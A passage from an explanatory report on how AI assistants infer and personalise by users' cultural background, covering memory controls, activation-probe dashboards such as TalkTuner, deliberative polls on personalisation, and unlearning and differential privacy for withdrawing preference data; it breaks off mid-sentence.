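Forbidding inference is the simplest rule, and it respects a user's refusal to answer. The strongest objection is that an assistant can't do its job without some inference. Nearly every user who writes in Portuguese wants a reply in Portuguese, so the assistant has to recognise the language, which already suggests where the user might live. It also has to understand that a question about breaking a fast may concern Ramadan. Nor would a ban stop cultural cues from affecting answers, since OLMo 2's answers changed with users' dialect although it never identified their race. A narrower ban is more practical. The developer could forbid the assistant to store guesses about religion, ethnicity or politics, or to pass them to advertisers. An auditor can check stored notes far more easily than what a model infers while it writes.

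A question in Arabic gives an assistant good reason to answer in Arabic, but not to assume that the writer is religious or conservative. Such assumptions are also of doubtful practical benefit. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) cites research in which changing the language or cultural framing of prompts brought only limited gains in matching people's values.

Another rule is to disclose inferences, and Pawar and colleagues want developers to train models to tell users what the models are presuming. Users need this disclosure because they can't prevent an inference they don't foresee by choosing their words carefully. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 Americans did only a little better than chance when judging what a model could infer from short texts.

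Disclosing a guess is difficult mainly because the model may never have made one. If a name has only made some words more probable, asking the model what it assumed will produce a new guess, not a record of what influenced the earlier answer. The profiles that Seki collected have this problem. Displaying a guess can also expose the user. For instance, a relative might see on a shared screen that the assistant has inferred that the user has left her religion. Disclosure works best when it is specific to the answer, as when an assistant mentions that it chose Japanese dishes because of the user's name and offers other dishes. An interface can also display stored guesses, as long as users can correct them.

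A developer could instead have the assistant ask before acting on an inference. Participants in PRISM-X preferred systems that ask to systems that infer. But frequent questions would be tedious, and the question itself can offend. If an assistant asks a user whether she is Muslim after seeing only her surname, it has already done the profiling that the rule was supposed to prevent. The assistant can often avoid this by asking about the need behind the request. "Are there foods you avoid?" gets a more useful answer than a question about religion, and it works equally well for a vegetarian. But an assistant can't ask about an inference if it doesn't detect that the inference is influencing its response.

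The last option is to allow inference but limit its effects. The developer sends the same question many times with different names, dialects and earlier conversations, and checks that the advice stays the same wherever background should not matter. This has the advantage of also covering changes in advice that occur without any guess about the user's background. The tests need several kinds of cue, because Tonneau and colleagues' results show that a single cue can easily mislead.

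Finding an unwanted effect is easier than removing it. Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base advice on any characteristics of the user, but this helped only with political questions. Yan and colleagues found that a similar instruction sometimes increased stereotyping. They had more success comparing the model's internal activity with and without a cue, then subtracting the difference while the model wrote its answer. In three small models, this reduced the cue's influence at least as well as the instruction did and left general ability largely intact. But removing the influence of one attribute without disturbing another worked only for some models and attributes. For salary advice, a cruder remedy is to answer without loading earlier conversations.

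The strongest consent-based objection to limiting only the effects of inference is that it permits secret profiling. A company could pass every test of equal advice and still keep a record of each user's probable religion. The rule also requires somebody to decide which differences in advice are legitimate, and users from the same community may disagree about whether a recipe suggestion is thoughtful or presumptuous.

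The choice is easier to make separately for each use, since no single rule covers them all. Assistants should match the user's language without asking. For food, clothing and customs, they can start with a varied answer and adapt it once the user says what she wants. Medical, legal and salary advice should stay the same when only the cultural cues change, and developers should have to show this by testing. Assistants should not save a guess about a user's religion, ethnicity or politics to memory unless the user has seen it and agreed.

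## How can users see, correct and switch off cultural personalisation?

A user can agree to a saved guess about her religion only if the assistant shows it to her, and her agreement means little if she can't change her mind later. The simplest control is a text box where she describes herself, and the deepest shows what the model infers as it writes. Deeper controls affect more of what shapes an answer, but users have a harder time checking that they work.

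### A profile in the user's own words

Some assistants let a user write a few lines about herself and how she would like them to reply. The model receives these lines along with her messages in each conversation. She knows what the lines contain because she wrote them, and she can withdraw them by deleting the text.

However, the model also processes everything else she writes, and may give it more weight. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested how models respond to stereotypical cues, such as a user's interest in clothing design. The researchers examined the models' internal states and asked them questions whose answers depended on who the user was. In every model tested, stereotypes led the model to assume a different gender from the one the user had stated. The finding concerns gender, but a model could plausibly also treat a man with an Arabic name as Muslim after he writes that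 he is Christian.

Users can partly avoid being stereotyped by writing instructions instead of labels. If a user writes "I'm Korean", the model may answer as it would for an average Korean, the kind of stereotyping that Zhong and colleagues measured. An instruction such as "Take my parents' wishes seriously, but the decision is mine" gives the model clearer guidance and reveals less about the user.

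### Memory that users can edit

An assistant with memory writes its own notes about the user. In ChatGPT, the model can call a tool that saves a sentence for later conversations. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks for breakfast ideas, is offered an omelette and replies that she is vegan. Meta AI can save that detail and use it the next time she wants a recipe.

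Most of the memories ChatGPT saves about users are accurate. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 of them and found that 84% were directly grounded in what the user had written, leaving about 330 that were not. About half of the memories recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, which is harder to check than a name or a diet. For example, after a single conversation about a wedding, an assistant might save "defers to her family", which the user could find half true.

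Seeing where a saved memory came from would help users correct it. Dash and colleagues were able to trace each memory to the message that triggered it, using records that participants had downloaded from OpenAI. OpenAI therefore already holds this information and could display the message beside the memory, perhaps with a label showing whether the memory is a quotation or a guess.

People who use memory features want to correct and limit what an assistant remembers, as well as delete it. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), participants complained that assistants remembered things inaccurately or applied them in the wrong context. Some wanted to edit individual notes or set them to expire, and one wanted to write the notes himself, without the model "refining" them. A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of chatbots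 that people set up for emotional support, suggested blocking some memories for a while and restoring them later. This would suit someone who is questioning her faith and doesn't want every answer to assume it, but isn't ready to erase years of notes. These requests come from small interview studies, so they show what a good design might include but not how many people would use it.

Another approach is to keep sensitive details out of memory. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword a user's request before she sends it, so that the assistant can't attribute the sensitive detail to her. More than 94% of the reworded requests prevented this while keeping a similar meaning. The method is less promising for cultural requests, because a useful answer often depends on the sensitive detail. If a tool removes Ramadan from a request for Ramadan dinner ideas, it protects the user's privacy, but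 the suggestions may not suit someone who is fasting.

### Separate switches for personalisation and training

Consent to personalisation doesn't imply consent to training, so an assistant needs a switch for each. One user may like personalised recipes but not want her messages used to train the next model. Another may be happy to contribute to training but dislike it when an assistant brings up his religion.

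Two widely used assistants show how the settings can differ in practice.

| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| How it saves details | When the user asks, or when the assistant considers them useful | When the user asks, or when it picks them up from context in one-to-one chats |
| What users can do with saved details | Review, update and delete them | View a list and delete them |
| Limits on what it saves | Sensitive details, such as race, religion and health, only if the user asks | No details that are inappropriate or unsafe |
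| Training on chats | On by default, according to King and colleagues | Meta uses interactions to improve its AI |

The entries on ChatGPT's memory rely on Dash and colleagues' description of OpenAI's documentation, and King and colleagues read the privacy policies in 2025. Companies often revise these settings, so users should check the current ones. According to a Meta help page, Meta AI users can tap a "Memory updated" message to see the saved details. This notice is useful, but it appears after the assistant has saved the details, so users can object to the saving but can't consent to it beforehand.

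Assistants can also personalise answers with information that isn't in the memory list. Meta AI uses location to make its answers more relevant. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's search history. Someone who has deleted every note about her background may therefore still get answers shaped by where she lives or what she has searched for. A switch labelled "personalisation" should cover all these sources, or the settings page should list the ones the switch leaves on.

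### Notes kept outside the platform

If the user's own phone or computer holds the notes, the company doesn't have to store them. An assistant can request access to the notes relevant to a prompt, and the user can refuse. But if the model runs on the company's servers, the company still receives any note the model uses. Running the model on the user's device is the only way to avoid sending those notes.

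Portable memory, which a user can take from one assistant to another, would let her correct a mistaken note about her background once instead of in every product. Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a meeting at Stanford, proposes a shared technical standard for this, the Human Context Protocol. It criticises current personalisation for being tied to platforms, scattered across tools and based on short-term behaviour that poorly represents people's real goals.

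It would also put more information in one place. A thief would need to open only one file, and every new app would have a reason to ask for all of it. The standard would therefore have to let users share single facts. A restaurant app, for example, needs to know that a user doesn't eat pork, but not why.

### Showing what the model has inferred

All these controls apply to text that someone could read, but a model's internal state can also represent something about a user that never appears in text. TalkTuner, a research prototype from 2024, was the first worked-out design for letting ordinary users see and change such representations.

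One of its designers, Viegas (2024), presented a conversation in which something in a chatbot appeared to have "flipped" when a dress came up, raising the question of whether the chatbot had an internal model of the user's gender. To investigate, the designers looked inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open language model, for signs of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

While a model processes a conversation, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. TalkTuner reads them with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. The designers trained the probes on artificial conversations in which they knew each imagined user's attributes. For each possible value, such as "college-educated", a probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1:

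score = w · h + b

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose there are only two activations, h = (0.2, −0.4), with w = (3, 4) and b = 0. The score is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × (−0.4) = −1, so the confidence that the user went to college is about 27%.

A dashboard beside the chat shows these confidences as percentages and updates them as the conversation continues. The probe was trained on artificial conversations, which probably contain clearer and more stereotypical cues than real ones, so the percentages could easily be too high. For example, the probe could be right about fewer than 80% of the users for whom it shows 80%.

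If the user disagrees with a reading, she can pin a different value. TalkTuner then shifts the activations in the direction of the corresponding weights while the model writes its answer. In the simplified example, moving the activations 0.6 units in the direction of the weights, (0.6, 0.8), changes them to (0.56, 0.08). This raises the score to 2 and the confidence to about 88%. The rest of the model uses the shifted activations, which makes different words more probable. A user who pins a high socioeconomic status and asks again for a travel plan might be offered more expensive hotels.

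Shifting the activations along a probe's weights always raises that probe's score, whether or not the answer improves. To tell whether the shift helped, a designer has to compare the answers, and a user should do the same before trusting a pinned value.

The designers tested TalkTuner with 19 people, who used the chatbot with and without the dashboard. Participants liked seeing the internal state and felt more in control, and the display helped them notice biased behaviour. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) summarises the result as better self-reported transparency and user experience. This is encouraging for a first prototype, but participants' feeling of control doesn't show that they actually had it. The sample is also too small to show whether a dashboard works equally well for users from different cultures.

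### What culture would add

TalkTuner has a short list of possible values for each of its four attributes. These lists are already crude, since the gender probe distinguished only men and women, and a list of cultures would be much cruder. A woman who grew up in Vienna with a Turkish father and a German mother doesn't fit well into any single entry. Even if the display allowed several entries, it would show her as, for example, 60% one culture and 40% another, when she may be fully both.

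Training a cultural probe requires conversations labelled by culture. A developer could have a language model invent them, but then the probe will learn the model's stereotypes. Collecting real conversations means asking people for the same sensitive information that a privacy control is supposed to protect. The finished probe could also be used to sort users by religion or ethnicity. A company that built one to show users their own results could run it on every conversation and keep the results. This risk seems to be the strongest reason not to build a probe for deployed products, though auditors could use one in a closed test to find out what a model represents.

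Another problem with pinning a culture is that it doesn't let the user choose what the model associates with that culture. If she pins "Indian", the activations shift towards the model's existing associations with Indians, which may be the average, a stereotype or an outdated custom.

A better display might show the features of an answer that culture tends to affect, with settings for how direct the advice is, how much weight it gives to the family's wishes and whether it assumes any religious practice. Users could judge these settings without naming an ethnicity, and could change them for one conversation. Nobody appears to have tested such a design. Some of these features may not correspond to a single clean direction in a model, in which case a written instruction would work better than pinning that feature inside the model.

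### Successors to TalkTuner

Since TalkTuner, researchers have found similar internal directions for the same four attributes in several other open models. Later work has also changed how people can examine a model's internal state and what they look for in it.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) replaces fixed categories with questions in ordinary language. One part of the system compresses a model's activations into a small set of concepts. The other part, a second language model, receives only those concepts and a question about the first model's behaviour, and writes an answer. The researchers trained both parts mainly on ordinary web text, without labels, and report that the method can reveal hidden attributes of users. A user could in principle ask what the model has inferred about her family, which no probe in TalkTuner could answer. But the second model can make its own mistakes,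 and users may find its fluent sentences more convincing than a percentage.

In one case study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces how a model guesses a user's gender. The user mentions a fact about themselves, such as a liking for lifting heavy weights, and asks for the information box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. The researchers then trace how the model arrived at the gender it fills in. Their examples include non-binary users. This method could eventually let an assistant show users which words led to a guess, which would help them correct it. However, the researchers call their dataset relatively contrived, because it forces the model to state a guess that it might never make in a normal conversation.

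*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* describes a display of how the chatbot's own traits change during a conversation, and reports that it improved users' judgment of how the chatbot's behaviour drifts. This may be the more practical approach for cultural personalisation, because a user who sees that the assistant has become more flattering or more cautious can react without anyone having classified her. However, the display won't show whether her background caused the change.

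### What people say they want

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several deliberative polls on AI with Meta. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers survey questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey questions again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a poll held in October 2023 with 1,545 people in four countries. The table shows how many supported each proposal after deliberation.

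| AI chatbots should… | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 30.2% | 24.7% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| use past conversations if the user is informed | 77.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 74.5% |
| use past conversations if the user is informed and can access and delete them | 83.4% | 81.4% | 87.8% | 78.0% |
| use other data, such as online activity | 65.0% | 32.1% | 58.5% | 43.4% |
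| use such data with the user's permission | 83.2% | 58.4% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| prioritise standardised answers that don't rely on user data | 61.2% | 57.0% | 57.2% | 64.6% |

Telling users that their past conversations would be used raised support for the practice by 40 to 50 percentage points, while letting them access and delete the data added only another 3 to 7. Before the discussions, access and deletion had added at most 1.5 points in any country. People apparently object to secret use at once but need time to see why deletion matters. Even with notice and deletion, 5% to 9% remained opposed, and they need a way to turn personalisation off because a majority can't consent on their behalf.

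Later polls asked about culture more directly. In October 2024, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa preferred AI agents tailored to a culture or region to standardised ones. They also supported agents that remember past conversations, "as long as" transparency and user controls were in place, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. The lab's announcement, *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, uses "especially if" instead, which makes the controls sound less like a condition.

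In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States took part in a forum backed by Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, and again favoured cultural tailoring. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted it to be based on what users say directly, not inferred automatically from location or language. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* similarly reports a preference for asking users about norms over making assumptions. Neither summary reports how strong this preference was. Still, it agrees with what PRISM-X participants said, and it is the best public evidence that people distinguish cultural personalisation from cultural guessing.

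### What these answers can't show

The wording of the questions about past conversations, reproduced in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), favoured personalisation. In each of the three proposals, the chatbot would use the conversations "to offer the best user experience", and none of them mentions sensitive inferences or training. A note defines "informing" as somehow reminding or notifying users that the chatbot has been designed in a particular way, so even a vague banner might qualify. Support for using past conversations with notice therefore does not show that people would support an assistant that infers someone's religion after a brief notice.

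Some people also agreed with proposals that seem to conflict. In Brazil, 83.2% supported using online activity with permission and 61.2% supported prioritising standardised answers, so at least 44.4% supported both. They may have wanted standardised answers as the default and personalisation as an option, or they may simply have found both statements agreeable. The poll doesn't show which explanation is right, and a developer needs to know that to choose a default.

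The samples may also be unrepresentative. YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people for the 2023 forum, and fewer than one in ten took part. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may still differ from those who aren't. Meta, which has a commercial interest in personalisation, chose the four countries, though an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and Stanford published the unfavourable results along with the others.

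Opinions on these questions aren't settled either. Hewitt and colleagues had Americans discuss policy proposals with an AI model, including those from the 2023 forum. After conversations of about ten minutes, 43.8% of those who discussed the forum's AI proposals said their views had changed. Individual answers moved by an average of 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while Americans' average support in the original poll differed by only 0.54 points between notice alone and notice with deletion. Some of the individual movement is noise, since people rarely give the same answer twice. Individual changes also partly cancel out in an average. But a company shouldn't treat one survey answer, or one click on a consent screen, as a person's lasting decision.

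A poll can't show what people will do. Someone who strongly supports a right to delete her history may never open the page where she could delete it.

### When controls fail

Some controls fail because users don't find them. One participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* said that users "can't choose to improve or modify memories". His assistant may have lacked this option or he may have overlooked it, but either way he couldn't use it. Developers can make controls easier to find by putting them beside the responses they affect. For example, if an assistant suggests a restaurant because of a saved note, a link beside the suggestion could open the note for the user to correct.

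A dashboard of the model's internal guesses about a user may show a guess that has no effect on the answer, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. It may also show nothing when the user's background does affect the answer. For example, a dashboard might have missed the effect of dialect that Tonneau and colleagues found in OLMo 2. The second error is more harmful because it falsely reassures people. A dashboard should therefore come with evidence that changing a displayed value changes the answers, and a warning that other cues may also affect them.

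Edits can also fail to change what the assistant does. If a user deletes the note "is Hindu" but the assistant can still read the conversations that led it to that guess, it may make the same guess again. A reliable deletion would have to remove the note, prevent the assistant from recreating it and stop it from drawing on those conversations. Conversations that a developer has already used to train a model pose a separate and harder problem.

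The simplest check is to compare answers with a control on and off, but one comparison is weak evidence because a model's answers often vary by chance. Wang and colleagues had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same questions into their own accounts, then put the questions to the bare models, without any account. When asked to recommend five companies, the bare models included Tesla 93% of the time, while the users' accounts included it 35% of the time. Personalisation may not explain the whole gap, since a consumer app can also add its own instructions. But the gap means that a developer can't show that an off switch works by testing the bare model.

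A proper test of the off switch would compare answers from one account with personalisation on, the same account with it off, and a fresh account, repeating each question many times. Suppose an assistant suggests halal restaurants in 5% of answers from the fresh account, 60% with personalisation on and 30% with it off. Personalisation added 55 percentage points and switching it off removed 30 of them, so almost half of the effect remains even though the settings page shows personalisation as off.

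Few users will ask the same question hundreds of times, so someone else has to run these tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers anonymised or realistic artificial user profiles and explain how their personalisation works. An auditor could then set up test accounts that differ only in apparent religion or ethnicity, delete the relevant notes and measure any personalisation that remains.

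## Can people withdraw their data after a model has been trained on it?

When a user deletes a stored note, the assistant can no longer read it. Data is harder to remove from a trained model because training spreads each person's influence across billions of numbers, mixed with everyone else's, so a developer can't simply look it up and erase it. Trying to remove that influence is called unlearning.

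### Where one participant's answers end up

Suppose a participant compares 67 pairs of replies, the typical number in Community Alignment. In one pair, where both replies are to a grieving user, she prefers the one about faith. A year later, she asks to withdraw her data.

| Where her answers are | What deletion can achieve | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The team's raw record | Complete removal, if the team can tell which record is hers | Nothing, once the team has also cleared its backups |
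| The published dataset | Removal from the next version | Earlier versions |
| Other people's downloads | Removal where the team knows who has a copy and can require them to act | Every copy it doesn't know about |
| The reward model | Complete removal by retraining | Scores it has already given to other models |
| The final model | Complete removal by retraining, otherwise a partial reduction | Released copies, and models trained on its answers |

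Copies of a dataset can spread beyond its publisher's control. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) used a reformatted copy of Anthropic's HH dataset that a third party had put online, with 112,000 training examples. If an HH annotator withdrew, Anthropic could correct its own file but not that copy. Nobody could tell which choices in the copy were hers.

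The models can also reveal their training data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) presents a way to infer whether a particular preference record was used to train a model. Models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, were more vulnerable to this than models trained with a reward model. DPO therefore leaves one fewer model to correct when a participant withdraws, but makes it easier to infer from the language model that their data was used.

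*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models readily reproduce data from the later stages of their training. If a developer trains a new model on an old model's answers (distillation), the new model also learns indirectly from the participant. Correcting only the old model may not last if the two models keep learning from each other, a situation that *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation* (2026) considers. Suppose a developer removes all of the participant's influence from a large model, but a smaller one still carries 60% of her original influence. If the large model then picks up a tenth of what the smaller one carries, 6% of her original influence returns.

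### Training again without her

The most certain method is to delete her answers and train the model again from the start. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to define success. The computer processes training examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Unlearning therefore succeeds if each possible model is as likely to result from training with her data and then removing it as from training without it.

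Retraining without a person's data meets this definition automatically, but it is expensive. With preference data, the developer has to retrain the reward model and then repeat the language model training that used its scores. Doing this for each request would be impractical. Leaving the person's data out of the next model costs very little, because the developer is going to train that model anyway. The developer also has to retrain the reward model without their data, or their choices will affect the new model through the scores.

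### Splitting the data into 20 parts

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to get the same result, called SISA, in which a developer prepares for withdrawals before training. Applied to a reward model with 3,000 participants, it would work like this:

1. Divide the participants into 20 parts of 150, keeping all of one person's comparisons together.
2. Train a separate reward model on each part, and average their 20 scores whenever a reply needs one.
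3. When someone withdraws, delete her comparisons and retrain only the model for her part, on the other 149 people.

The other 19 models never processed her data, so the developer repeats only about 5% of the training. It can reduce the retraining further by dividing each part into 50 slices, each containing three people's data, then adding the slices one at a time and saving a copy of the model before each one. If her data is in slice 40, the developer goes back to the copy saved just before it and repeats only the last 11 slices, without her data.

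The savings shrink as more people leave. If K people withdraw at random and the developer handles their requests together, the average number of parts it must retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95^K)

Eight withdrawals affect about 7 parts, and 60 affect about 19. This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues, who found that splitting stops saving time once there are about three times as many withdrawals as parts.

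The experiments used 20 parts with 50 slices each on classification tasks. Retraining was 4.63 times faster for eight requests on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had too little data. Starting from models already trained on other images reduced the loss to about two points. Reward models normally start from a trained language model, so they might also lose little accuracy, but these experiments didn't test that.

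Training a language model on the reward models' scores adds another stage. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) deals with a similar chain, in which a "teacher" model labels data for a "student". When someone withdraws their data from the teacher's training set, the developer has to update every label that the affected teacher helped to produce, then partly retrain the student. Splitting saves work only if the developer has split both the teacher's training and the student's.

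Cultural data are awkward to divide. If 40 participants belong to a small minority, a random split puts about two in each part, and none of the 20 models can learn much about them. Keeping them together gives one model enough data, but *UnPII* (2026) notes that differences between parts can introduce bias. Bourtoule and colleagues show that a company can save more time by grouping people who are likely to withdraw, such as those in countries where more people request deletion. For a cultural dataset, that could mean sorting participants by country, which would create such differences between the parts.

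*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the guarantee also fails when people decide whether to withdraw after seeing how the model has changed. Their decisions then depend partly on how chance shaped the existing models, so the remaining models no longer follow the same probability distribution as freshly trained ones. People would often decide this way, since a bad answer is an obvious reason to withdraw.

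### Approximate unlearning

If a developer hasn't split its data, it can adjust the finished model instead. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. Training on the participant's choice raised the reward model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer the reply about faith, and each reverse step lowers that estimate a little.

It is hard to know when to stop. Suppose the model gives her choice a probability of 0.88. Without her data it might have been 0.87, because many other participants made similar choices. Reversing until the probability reaches 0.5 would erase their influence too, and going further would teach the model the opposite of what she said. The right stopping point is the probability a model retrained without her data would give, but finding it would require the retraining that the developer is using this method to avoid.

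The final language model then needs a separate correction. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment*, researchers first reversed the influence of selected comparisons on the reward model, then trained the language model further with the corrected reward model's scores. This improved the language model's answers, as intended, but the researchers did not measure how much of the selected comparisons' influence remained.

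Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) compare unlearning with retraining in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*. They removed the influence of rejected replies in SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about harmful requests. The table shows the average score another model gave the answers (higher is better) and one measure of how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on other data, while NPO limits how far training is reversed.

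| | Llama 2, average score | Llama 3.1, average score | Llama 3.1, attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −20.36 | −19.83 | 84.8% |
| Retrained | −18.24 | −17.91 | 74.0% |
| Gradient ascent | −19.10 | −18.01 | 82.9% |
| GradDiff | −19.55 | −18.48 | 82.9% |
| NPO | −20.04 | −17.99 | 86.0% |

On Llama 2, gradient ascent moved the average score 59% of the way from the original model to the retrained one, and NPO moved it 15%. On Llama 3.1, both moved it about 95% of the way, but gradient ascent reduced successful attacks by less than a fifth as much as retraining did, and NPO made attacks slightly more successful. A developer who checked only the average score would have wrongly concluded that both methods had nearly matched retraining.

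The result of removing data from a trained model can also depend on when the model learned it. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained five Llama and Qwen models on four datasets, one of which contained 4,500 artificial examples of refusing unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, changing only the refusals' place in the training order, and then tried to remove the refusals with three methods. The other datasets stayed in the same order, so all four versions had the same target, a model retrained without the refusals, but they differed widely after removal. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, the log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. Accuracy on maths problems after removal also varied by more than 20% between some versions.

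In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, removal had the least effect on the version that had learned refusals last. Developers usually train on preference data late, so someone who changes her mind soon afterwards may be asking when her data is hardest to remove. Yu and colleagues tested only methods that use just the data to be removed, so their result isn't evidence against SISA.

Neither study removed an individual participant's choices. Feng and colleagues describe the effect of a single example on a model as nearly negligible, and they examined groups of 32 examples to get a visible result. This suggests that one person's choices have little influence on others, but it also makes that person's withdrawal almost impossible to verify.

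### Removed or only hidden?

A model may stop producing something that it still contains. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal from suppression, which prevents certain outputs, and argues that the two have very different policy consequences. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) used several common unlearning methods to reduce a Llama model's accuracy on selected facts to 0%. Further training meant to restore the facts brought accuracy above 60% in the worst case, and even harmless further training restored some of them in most of the unlearned models. Facts are easier to test than preferences, but a developer should expect the same risk for preferences whenever it updates a model after unlearning.

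Checking a model's behavior is not enough to confirm that someone's data has been removed. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) examined requests to remove people's demonstrations from a robot's training. Some edits to the model restored the robot's performance to almost the level of a retrained one, but did not reduce the evidence that it had learned from the demonstrations. An audit using 19 comparison models distinguished every edited model from the retrained ones.

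*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) argues that a person who asks for deletion is entitled to evidence of it. The paper tests eleven deletion methods on questions about invented authors, checking whether each method removes the data, preserves the model's other knowledge, hides the removal from outsiders and gives the provider evidence to show the user. None passed all four tests. Ten failed to preserve the model's other knowledge, and the other let outsiders detect what it had removed.

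Their own remedy improves the scores, but it suppresses the data's influence on answers without removing the data from the model. The provider must keep running the original model, which was trained on the data the person asked to withdraw. That model still drafts every answer, and a filter rejects drafts that seem to draw on those data. The provider's evidence would show her that the filter works, which is useful if she fears that the model will repeat her words, but it would not prove that her data had been removed.

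Unlearning can create new privacy risks. Anyone who has the model from before and after a withdrawal can compare the two versions for signs of whose data was removed. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that such comparisons revealed more than attacks on the original model alone. In a test on an image model, unlearning also made many of the people or items still in the training data easier to detect. Developers can make the comparison less informative about any one person by processing withdrawals in large batches.

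### Limiting influence beforehand

Instead of removing a person's influence later, a developer can limit it from the start. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in her data, M a training procedure that includes some randomness, and T any set of possible results. The procedure satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if

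Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T]

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with her data as without them. With ε = 0.1, the limit is e^0.1 ≈ 1.105, so her taking part can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. With ε = 0, nobody's data would have any effect and the model would learn nothing. Developers usually achieve the limit by capping how much each contribution can change the model and adding enough random noise to hide a change of that size.

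The guarantee is much weaker for groups. Each departure can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^0.1, so if 50 people leave together, the limit becomes e^(0.1 × 50) = e^5 ≈ 148. The real effect may be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one.

The developer also has to decide whether to protect each comparison or each person. If it sets ε = 0.1 for each comparison, the limit for the participant's 67 comparisons together is e^6.7 ≈ 812. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports performance comparable to ordinary preference training, but it protects single records and leaves protection of whole users to future work. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) protects all of a user's choices, and finds that a standard technique that works acceptably for single records works less well for whole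 users. Its guarantee doesn't cover the prompt and the replies, which *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) points out may be sensitive too. In cultural data they often matter more than the choices, since a question about leaving one's religion reveals more than which answer the person liked.

A community's preference can remain clear in published data after one member withdraws. Suppose 400 of 500 participants from a community prefer the reply about faith, and the developer publishes this count with ε = 0.1. This adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 14, so the published figure might be 390 or 412. If one participant withdraws her data, the true count falls by at most one, and nobody can tell from the published figure. A model can therefore go on treating people like her as religious, even if she left because she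 disagreed with that.

But in a small community where 8 of 10 members prefer the reply about faith, the same amount of noise completely hides that preference. Strong protection for each person can therefore stop a model from learning the values of the minorities that cultural data were supposed to include.

Bourtoule and colleagues also object that differential privacy isn't deletion, because each person's data still contribute to the model. That is correct, though if the contribution is small enough, people may have little reason left to want deletion. Some unlearning methods offer a similar guarantee after training. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) gives the definition of certified unlearning, which compares an adjusted model with a retrained one using almost the same inequality, plus a small allowance for exceptions. However, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that most of the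 theory covers much simpler models than today's language models.

Differential privacy can also make published data safer. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns from private preferences under differential privacy, then uses the result to label replies to public prompts. A team could publish these artificial comparisons instead of the real ones, so that strangers never download a participant's own answers.

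### A promise a developer could keep

Cianfarani and Cohen conclude that unlearning methods are not yet suitable for large-scale deployment. A developer therefore shouldn't promise to remove someone's data from its existing models unless it is prepared to retrain them. It could honestly promise this:

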